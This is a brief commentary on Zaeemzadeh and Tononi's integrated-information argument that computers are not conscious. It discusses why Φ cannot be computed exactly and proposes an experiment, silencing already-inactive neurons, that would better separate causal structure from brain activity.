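Zaeemzadeh and Tononi write that one can show computers are not conscious in any meaningful sense, though they make this inference depend on the theory's continued success in humans. They then explain why exact values of Φ are infeasible to compute for realistic systems. The two statements are compatible because one can prove that a system breaks up into smaller ones without calculating the Φ of the whole.

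But most of that success concerns the complexity of brain activity, which a perfect simulation would reproduce. The conclusion about computers also depends on the claim that consciousness is determined by the causal structure of the hardware, not by the activity it simulates. Most experiments on people cannot test this claim, because activity and causal structure change together when someone falls asleep or goes under anaesthesia. Disabling neurons that are already silent would change the causal structure while leaving the activity nearly the same, so that experiment would be more relevant to computers than another comparison of waking and sleep.
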